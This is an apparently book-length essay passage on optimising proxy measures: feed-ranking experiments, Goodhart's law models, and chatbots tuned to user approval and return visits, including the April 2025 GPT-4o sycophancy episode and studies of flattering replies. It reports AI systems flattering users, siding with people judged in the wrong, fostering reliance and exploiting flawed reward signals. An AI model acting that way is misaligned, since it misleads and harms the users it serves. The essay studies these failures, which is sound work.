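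For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 Americans in the summer of 2023 to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. The researchers found no significant effect on subjective wellbeing.

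Use went up with no detectable change in wellbeing, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and the plausible range for the rise in engagement was 0.03 to 0.25 SD. If the wellbeing estimate was about as imprecise, a rise or fall in wellbeing as large as the change from leaving Facebook would not have been distinguishable from chance.

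Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on, as people who moved to the chronological feed kept their political views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so they still saw their posts. A similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also found that a chronological feed reduced engagement without changing political attitudes. Experiments that only switch an algorithm off may therefore understate the effects it has already had, and this could include effects on mood.

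A chronological feed is also an odd alternative, because it gives most space to whoever posts most often and does not try to select what is good for people. A more informative experiment would assign people for several months to feeds that maximise different measures, one of them engagement and another closer to what users say they value, and ask how their lives were going. Gauthier and colleagues mention an independent study that did part of this. It used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X's feed, which changed how people felt about the other party. This is evidence that ranking can affect feelings while people stay on the platform, though feelings about a political party are only a small part of wellbeing.

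## Why goods left out of the measure decline

Experiments can show that a feed raised engagement without raising wellbeing, but not why something people value would decline when nobody wants it to. Most theoretical work on this question starts from scarcity. A screen fits only so many posts, and an evening has only so many hours. An algorithm that gives more of this space and time to what the measure counts has to take it from something else, and taking it from an unmeasured good does not lower the score.

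### A world with unmeasured goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The world has L attributes, and the designer always prefers more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up more of a limited supply of resources, so some combinations are impossible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The designer can't write down everything that matters, so the measure depends on only some of the L attributes. An optimiser then changes the world step by step to raise the measure as far as resources allow.

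By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every unmeasured attribute is then at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute. That would increase the measure, so the state would not be final.

The decline of an unmeasured good can be harmless. Suppose a platform has ten slots to fill with two kinds of post, and one kind is always worth twice as much as the other. Maximising a measure that counts only the better kind will fill all ten slots with it, which is the best possible result. The decline becomes harmful when people want some of each kind.

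Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be made arbitrarily large. Suppose that, for any level of value, however low, the possible states at least that good all lie within a limited region, so that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Optimising any incomplete measure will then eventually push value below that level, provided that an unmeasured attribute can fall low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer measures and whichever algorithm does the optimising. This condition on states is also necessary, because where it fails, an optimiser can push some incomplete measure to its limit while value keeps returning to a tolerable level.

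Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds when each further increase in an attribute matters less to people than the last, relative to the resources it requires.

### How an early gain becomes a loss

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality (such as meaningful interactions), diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents limited attention and screen space. The designers measure only ad revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

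The table adds some assumptions to theirs. No attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) to match their description of a chronological or random feed that is high in diversity and wellbeing. The optimiser raises the two measured attributes together and lowers the other two together.

| Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | Measure | Total value | Value without ad revenue |
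|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.1 |

Value rises from 16 to 20 as the measure rises from 2 to 10. A designer who checked at that point would find that the measure had worked well and might reasonably keep raising it. Every further increase lowers value, which ends at 14.1, below where it started. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which raising the proxy lowers the true goal, and here that range begins at 10.

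The exchange rate between the goods explains the turn. At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources for about seven times as much ad revenue. By the fourth row the rate has reversed, and a little more ad revenue requires giving up about seven times as much diversity. Moving from the fourth row to the last raises the measure by 1% but reduces the remaining value by almost 12%.

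The total in the model is value to the designer, which includes ad revenue. The last column excludes ad revenue, as a user might. Value to users peaks much earlier, when the measure is a little over 6. It has fallen back to its starting level by the time the designer is best off, and it ends at less than half that level.

Near the designer's peak, the measure can change a lot while total value hardly changes. Value is 19.7 when the measure is 8 and 19.5 when it is 12. An experiment comparing those two points would find 50% more engagement and probably no detectable change in value. In the 2023 experiment on X, the algorithm raised engagement with no significant effect on wellbeing. That result is consistent with a platform near such a peak, but equally consistent with the choice of feed having little effect on wellbeing.

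The floor of zero limits the damage in this version. If the designers measured three of the four attributes, value would end at 17.3, which is better than the start but short of 20. If they measured only one, it would end at 10.

### All the goods counted, but at the wrong rate

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a measure can include every attribute and still trade them off wrongly, so adding the missing goods to the measure may not be enough. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system spends a fixed budget on ingredients. The restaurant can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones, and the system's measure rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the measure gives enough weight to the number of meals, the system scores best by sacrificing satisfaction completely.

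Suppose the measure in the recommendation example includes all four attributes but gives the first two ten times as much weight as the others. Value then ends at 15.5, still below the starting 16. With weights of two to one it ends at 19, so rough weights can achieve most of the possible gain if they aren't too far from the true ones.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that harmful measures of this kind exist. The proof does not show how often a designer would end up with one. The result also depends heavily on which combinations of goods are possible. Maximising a measure that rises with every good at least wastes no resources, since no good can then increase without another decreasing.

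### Effort moves to the rewarded task

Economists had described much the same shift in human workers thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. Earlier economic models assumed a worker had a single task, so they could represent only the supporters' argument.

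In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has several tasks and a limited willingness to work. They also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and will divide it as the employer asks. A bonus for one task can then increase total effort, but it also changes how the worker divides that effort.

If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

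bonus = B₁ − dB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose both kinds of teaching are worth 10 an hour. If an extra hour of test practice displaces half an hour of discussion, the best bonus is 5. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate. And if test practice makes discussion easier, so that each hour of it leads to another half-hour of discussion, the bonus should be 15.

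They prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some care. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all his effort into finishing on time, so the owner does best to pay a fixed fee.

The fast-food chains they cite fit the theory. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually received no explicit incentive. A franchisee who lets her restaurant's reputation decline loses money when she sells it. This gives her a reason, which a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack, to look after what the sales figures leave out. Chains may have had other reasons for treating the two differently, but the difference would be hard to explain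 if rewarding sales were always a good idea.

When a product team has an engagement target, an engineer who might have investigated complaints about misleading headlines has a reason to work on autoplay instead. She can make that choice without wishing users any harm.

### Creators and clickbait

A platform's target also changes the behaviour of people who don't work for it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete to have their posts recommended. Each creator chooses how much quality to put into a post and how many tricks, such as a sensational headline. In one version,

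engagement = quality + tricks

user's gain = quality − tricks/t + a

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and a is the value of a post that took no effort. Tricks cost creators less than quality does. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those that the user would accept, meaning those that leave her no worse off than doing something else.

Suppose t = 1, a = 1 and tricks cost nothing. A post with quality 0.5 and no tricks gives the user a gain of 1.5, but its engagement is only 0.5. A rival post with the same quality and tricks of 1.5 has an engagement of 2 and gives her a gain of zero. The platform recommends the rival, so creators keep adding tricks until the user gains nothing and is on the point of leaving.

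If the platform recommended acceptable posts at random, neither quality nor tricks would help a creator, so everyone would publish effortless posts and the user would gain 1 from each. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and effortless posts have some value, engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random choice. If effortless posts have no value, users gain nothing under either method.

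Engagement ranking can beat random choice when users differ in tolerance, because a post that an impatient user will only just accept still has some value for a more tolerant one. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user, in a version of the model based on the two-selves model of users who stay longer than they want to. In these cases, engagement ranking does better than random choice when the two types are fairly similar in tolerance and worse when they are far apart, but nobody has worked out the general rule.

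Another result is that when users are alike, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what they see, because creators must still match each other's tricks and have less effort left for quality. The researchers infer that publishing the ranking formula could help, since creators would put less effort into working out how to game it. If users differ enough, ranking by quality can also produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does, once creators have adapted.

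The model predicts that better posts contain more tricks, since users will tolerate more annoyance to see them. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against survey data on Twitter's feeds, using a tweet's likes as a measure of quality and its author's anger as a measure of tricks. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are themselves a form of engagement, and angry tweets may simply attract more of them. The data therefore support the model only slightly.

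### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

A measure can also go wrong by rewarding something people value only for what it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. An AI assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she likes vegetables, when she actually dislikes them and wants to be healthy. If so, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

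They then build a small example with three states. In the common state little happens, and leaving it takes a long time. It leads to the means, which carries a penalty of 1. The means leads to the end, which brings a large reward and then returns to the common state.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a man uses an app to arrange dinners with his friends. Arranging a dinner takes a day and is a nuisance, which counts as −1. The dinner is the next day and counts as 100, and then about 100 days pass before everyone is free again. His average over the 102-day cycle is (100 − 1)/102, or roughly 0.97 a day.

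Now suppose the app's measure scores a day of arranging at 5, because people who arrange dinners usually seem to be getting something they want. Going through a full cycle then scores (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a day, whereas arranging for ever scores 5 a day. An algorithm that maximises this measure will keep the man sending messages about dates and restaurants and never let him get to dinner. His real average is then −1, the worst possible. This happens even though the measure counts the dinner at its full value, because it slightly overvalues the arranging.

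Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect in their three-state example, if the reward is large enough and the common state lasts long enough. They also prove that a standard way of learning goals from people's choices can produce the confusion, because people choose with the future in mind. This is a problem for revealed preference in general. Their main theorem covers only that example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best outcomes can't happen often and an unrewarding step towards them can be repeated at will. Messages, searches and profile views on a dating app all seem to be such steps.

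### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These models describe different ways a measure can fail, and Goodhart's law is loose enough to cover them all. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of someone who picks a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates won't all be the best players. Suppose quality and luck contribute equally to differences in articles' scores, and both follow bell curves. An article that scores 4 points above average will then typically be only 2 points better than average, so an editor who trusts the scores will tend to be disappointed. She is still right to prefer that article to one with a lower score, and she can correct for the exaggeration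 by halving each score's distance from the average.

Extremal failure is harder to anticipate. The measure and the goal move together over the usual range, but strong optimisation leads outside that range. People who use a language app for twenty minutes a day may learn more than those who use it for five, but that is little reason to expect six hours to be better. The recommendation example is similar, because its measure is reliable up to 10.

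In the causal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal but has no effect on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting for length then produces padding. Steele's wedding rings are an older example.

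Adversarial failure requires someone to manipulate the measure, as creators do with clickbait. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure too far is useless, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that whether the law is weak or strong depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, particularly on how common very large gaps are. If a few items have enormous scores for reasons unrelated to the goal, a search for the highest score will find them.

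### When the argument weakens

Unmeasured goods decline only when resources are scarce. Suppose the recommendation system had started at (1, 1, 3, 3), where the squares add up to only 20. The designers could then have raised ad revenue and engagement quality to 6.4 each without touching diversity or wellbeing, and value would have risen from 8 to 18.8. Fixing a bug that crashes an app is probably like this, since people use the app more and nobody loses anything. A team that runs out of such improvements and still has a target to meet will have to start taking resources from the other goods.

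The decline also depends on strong optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases in which AI systems exploited a flawed objective did little harm. In their model, disaster comes from extraordinary competence at pursuing a fixed objective, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces good results. A product team that tries a few changes a year may never get past the peak in the table. A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year and keeps the winners is much more likely to pass it, even though each test is a small step.

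A large loss also requires that the unmeasured goods can decline a long way. In the clickbait model, users leave as soon as a post would make them worse off, so their net benefit cannot fall below zero. This protects users only to the extent that they can judge what they are getting, and it does not protect people who never use the platform.

In a real case, I would first question such a model's assumption that more of one good always leaves less for the others.

 

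In practice, goods often support each other. Suppose bored people stop watching adverts, so that ad revenue can never exceed diversity. Maximising the same two measured attributes now leaves diversity at 4.1, because ad revenue depends on it. Wellbeing still falls to zero, and total value ends at 16.3, slightly above the start. Such a link protects only the good that the measure depends on, and only if the dependence shows up while the team is still measuring. The link was slow in Facebook's test of sending fewer notifications, where time spent fell before it rose.

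Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the same answer for people, because the best bonus is larger when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured task easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that optimising a proxy does not always make it harmful, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. None of these models estimates how strongly goods compete on any actual platform.

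### Limiting side effects and revising the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser to change any unmeasured attribute. Every gain in a suitable measure is then a gain in value, because nothing else changes. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), however, no improvement is possible under this rule. Diversity and wellbeing already use 98 of the 100 units of resources, so ad revenue and engagement quality can't rise together, and value stays at 16. The rule works better where there are resources to spare. It is also hard to apply, because the optimiser must keep many attributes fixed that nobody has specified.

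The other remedy is to revise the measure at regular intervals. At each review, the designers work out which attributes would add the most value per unit of resources, and measure those. At the starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), these are ad revenue and engagement quality, so the original measure is the right one. Its advantage shrinks as these two attributes grow and disappears when all four are at 5, so designers who stop there keep the full value of 20.

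This guarantee holds only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. Without that assumption, the optimiser might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The reviews must also be frequent compared with the speed of change.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. The designers measure only the attribute most worth increasing and the one that can shrink with the least harm, value both correctly, and hold everything else fixed. In the example, they might first trade diversity for ad revenue until both reach 5, raising value to 18, and then do the same with wellbeing and engagement quality, raising it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such steps leads to the best possible state, under assumptions they admit are hard to meet in practice.

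Product teams already use a partial version of the first remedy when they refuse to launch a change that slows page loading, but they can set such limits only for effects they record. Revising the measure also takes some knowledge of the unmeasured goods. Designers need to find out now and then which goods have become scarce, though they don't need a figure for every post. They also need to be willing to change a target the team is still meeting.

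## Chatbots tuned to approval and return visits

A chatbot's designers shape the words a user reads, whereas a feed's designers choose among posts that other people have written. Tuning a chatbot for approval or return visits can therefore change the answers someone gets about her marriage or her savings.

### How a thumbs-up changes a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, software trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into a new version of ChatGPT. Engineers first train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

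The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. People can't rate every reply, so engineers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. It learns from a sample of judgements by paid reviewers, or by users who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. In the standard method it gives each reply a score r, and engineers fit the scores to people's choices with the formula

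chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If people prefer a flattering reply to a frank one 60% of the time, the flattering reply scores about 0.4 higher. Reinforcement learning then favours higher-scoring replies, so the finished chatbot may flatter people far more than 60% of the time. Engineers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

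The weights on the different signals matter as much as they do in a ranking formula. In an invented example, a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.8 for general quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a 20% weight on approval, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights, it loses by 0.60 to 0.70. The flattering reply wins whenever approval has more than 37.5% of the weight. Suppose approval starts with no weight and three teams each propose adding 15 percentage points. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem, because the frank reply stays ahead after any one or two of them and falls behind only when all three are combined.

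Once a version is ready, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Users' approval can therefore influence both training and the choice between versions, which makes the test unlikely to reveal faults caused by rewarding approval in training.

### Predicting a return within six hours

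A/B tests of return visits take days, and a company can run only a limited number at once. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at Meta to predict the results before any user sees the version being tested.

They started with logged conversations and labelled each one by whether the user came back and began a new session within six hours. They trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to predict this label from the conversation and the assistant's reply. To compare a new version with the current one, they have both reply to the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations, and average the classifier's scores for each. A formula then converts the difference into a predicted change in engagement over a test:

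predicted change = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

Here d adjusts for the length of the test, each z is a fact about the two versions that Meta knows in advance, and each β is a weight learned from past experiments. One z is the difference in classifier scores. Another is whether the new version belongs to a more capable tier of models than the current one. The other two appear to measure the length and formatting of replies. Meta has not published the weights.

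Li and colleagues checked the formula against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It predicted a definite rise or fall in 75 of them. The experiments found a statistically significant change in the predicted direction in 58 of those cases, and in the opposite direction in none. The classifier's score alone predicted the wrong direction 31 times, always when the two versions came from different tiers. So a model trained to predict quick returns could be badly wrong even about engagement over a week. One possible explanation is that a more capable assistant finishes the job in one visit and gives people a reason to come back another day.

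The formula corrected these errors mainly by taking the tier into account. This helps less when Meta uses the tool for its everyday purpose, choosing which training checkpoints (saved stages of a model) and standing instructions to A/B test, because these versions usually come from the same tier. Within a tier, the formula's small advantage over the classifier alone could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also chose their analysis after the results were known, although the predictions came before the results.

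They write that the "optimization target is not user welfare", and that the six-hour label can't distinguish someone who returns because the assistant was useful from someone who returns because it was not. Suppose a woman asks how to restart her boiler. The log records a failure if the answer works and she doesn't open the app again that day, but a success if the answer doesn't work and she returns twenty minutes later. Bing's logs similarly recorded a success when a bug spoiled users' results.

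Meta's team uses the predictions to decide which versions to test, and says the predictions should never decide a launch. The team also keeps the classifier out of training, which avoids the most direct way for return visits to shape the chatbot's replies. But choosing the few highest-scoring versions from a large number of candidates still optimises for the measure. A version that helps people finish sooner might never be tested, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show how often this happens.

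### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the new version praised almost anything. The company later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

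OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account in May, it said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment, and it has not published the weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time.

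Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' impressions, which the company has since called the wrong decision.

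For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said the winning version, known internally as HH, had made users more likely to come back daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's own account mentions "usage patterns" but doesn't say that return visits decided which version was chosen, so that part of the story depends on unnamed staff.

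OpenAI changed its launch process afterwards. It promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also began adding tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but less so if they go on enjoying it.

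Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH is unlikely to explain many of these cases, since it was fully live for only a few days. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the version that the company restored. Cases collected by reporters show that conversations with a chatbot can go terribly wrong, but not how often they do, or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

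In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It validated users less, and outside psychiatrists judged it safer. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for those who wanted it. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that the company planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it every day.

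Those remaining users had tried the newer models and preferred the old one. Their preference would normally be good evidence that the old model benefited them, but it is weaker evidence if flattery also makes people worse at judging the advice they get.

### Whether people approve of bad advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for these effects in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The researchers first compared 11 widely used language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what a user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

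In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards everyone answered questions on seven-point scales.

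| Flattering reply compared with critical reply | Imagined disputes | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |

People who talked to the flattering chatbot also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis of these letters, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Whether the chatbot's style was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to people's judgements of the dispute. Telling them that the reply came from an AI system didn't help either, although they trusted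 it less.

The critical replies make these results harder to interpret. Nobody received a balanced reply, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot being instructed to disapprove. Cheng and colleagues explain that they omitted balanced replies because participants often took neutral ones as approval. In the live chats, nobody independent judged who was at fault. A participant who had done nothing wrong might have been right not to apologise, and the critical chatbot would have served her badly. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because a crowd had already judged them, but the participants had nothing at stake. All three experiments measured intentions after one exchange, not whether people later made peace or came back to the chatbot.

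There is still good reason to doubt approval as a measure of advice. When a user asks about a quarrel with her sister, the rating also comes from only one party to it. The sister, who doesn't get an apology, can't rate the reply.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations by whether they risked distorting a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one example, the chatbot writes a user's entire message to a partner, and the user appears to send it unchanged. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but more often when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on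 the chatbot's value judgements or scripts, which suggests regret, but stayed high when someone seemed to have acted on a false belief.

This study used real conversations, but nobody asked the users what happened next. The researchers measured the potential for harm, which software judged from the text. People who rate replies are also a small and perhaps unusual group. But the two studies have different weaknesses, and both indicate that approval can be highest where advice is poor, at least in personal matters. A thumbs-up is better evidence when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, because she quickly finds out whether the formula works.

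### Heavy use and lower wellbeing

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two studies of emotional attachment to ChatGPT in March 2025. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Talking to it by voice rather than by text made little difference to these outcomes.

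The MIT Media Lab presents this link only as a correlation. People who tend to form strong attachments, or who saw the chatbot as a friend, were also more likely to fare badly. As with teenagers and their phones, loneliness may lead to heavy use rather than result from it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers who worked on the study wanted ChatGPT to suggest breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed to act on. OpenAI introduced such reminders only months later, after reports of severe harm.

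In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, then 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers asked how large a part the chatbots played in users' daily lives, whether users talked to them for company, and how much users confided in them. People who scored high on any of these measures at the start tended to score high a year later, and high scores in the second survey were associated with lower wellbeing.

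The researchers estimate an indirect effect, the part of the link between early use and later wellbeing that runs through later use. They multiply the association between early and later use by the association between later use and wellbeing, after allowing for how people felt at the start. The estimates were between −0.02 and −0.03, so someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have wellbeing 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through this route. That is at most half the average gain from leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment, though the two studies measured wellbeing differently. Early use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing.

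A second calculation uses time with other people. Heavier chatbot users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two figures again gives about −0.02. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company.

The survey can't establish that. The researchers asked about time spent with others in person only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and wellbeing. An illness or a break-up during the year could have produced the same results by leaving someone unhappy, isolated and fond of her chatbot. Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who did return had started with lower wellbeing and lighter use. The analysis corrects for these differences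 only as far as the first survey recorded them. Character.AI may also have changed its models during the study, and the researchers had no way to find out.

### Relief from loneliness

Other studies find that AI companions help. Zhang and colleagues cite five in which chatbots appeared to reduce loneliness, give emotional support or make people feel heard. The best known are experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The reduction recurred each day for a week.

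Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 members of a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with chatbots. Some described growth and comfort, while others described distress or little change. The researchers conclude that a companion intensifies the emotional state a person brings to it. This might explain why studies disagree, but it is a hypothesis based on a small group that included no one who had left such a relationship, whether relieved or hurt.

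The findings may conflict less than they seem. A man who talks to a chatbot on a bad evening may feel better by bedtime, as in the short experiments. If he does so every evening and stops accepting invitations, he may be lonelier after a year. A rating at the end of each chat would record his relief but not the invitations he declined. If nobody was inviting him anywhere, relief might be the only effect, and a chatbot that cut him off for his own good would leave him worse off. Nobody has yet run a randomised experiment long enough to show which case is more common.

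### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Li and colleagues reject that inference for returns within six hours. The inference is safer for returns over weeks, because people have time to notice bad answers and try a competitor, although flattery may keep some users from noticing them.

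The published rules for the models themselves are stricter. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery. Since late 2025 it has also said that models should support people's ties with others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not flatter or try to increase engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, a standard close to informed-desire theories of wellbeing.

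These documents govern what a model should say, but they don't stop a product team from choosing the version that brings more people back or setting a target for daily users. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the April update.

Anyone with access to a chatbot can measure how often it sides with users who are in the wrong, because Cheng and colleagues have made their data and methods public. They recommend that regulators require such audits before release. But an audit's results apply only to the version tested, and OpenAI did not announce its April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

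An audit of replies also can't show why a chatbot flatters. To find out, a researcher would need to know the weights on the reward signals, the measures that decided each A/B test, and which versions the company rejected. The public knows about the choice of HH only from OpenAI's account and from employees who talked to reporters.

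## Measures meant to track value more closely

Social networks and video sites began looking for better measures than engagement before chatbot makers did. They have asked users what they thought of posts, tracked who was still using the service months later, paid reviewers to judge quality, and added buttons for rejecting posts. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from leaked Facebook documents and a 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues, which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

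A ranking formula needs a figure for every post and every reader, so engineers can add a new measure only if they can predict it from logged data. A team deciding whether to launch a feature needs only an average for each test group, so a measure that is useless for ranking may still be good enough to justify stopping a launch.

### Asking people

A platform can survey readers about individual posts by showing a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" with a small random sample of them. Engineers train a model on the answers to predict how each reader would answer for each post, then add the prediction to the ranking formula as they would a predicted click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. Random sampling has an advantage over clicks and likes, most of which often come from a small number of very active users.

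The predictions tend to be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model accounts for about 4% of the variation in answers. The same model can also predict answers well for posts about cats and badly for posts about politics.

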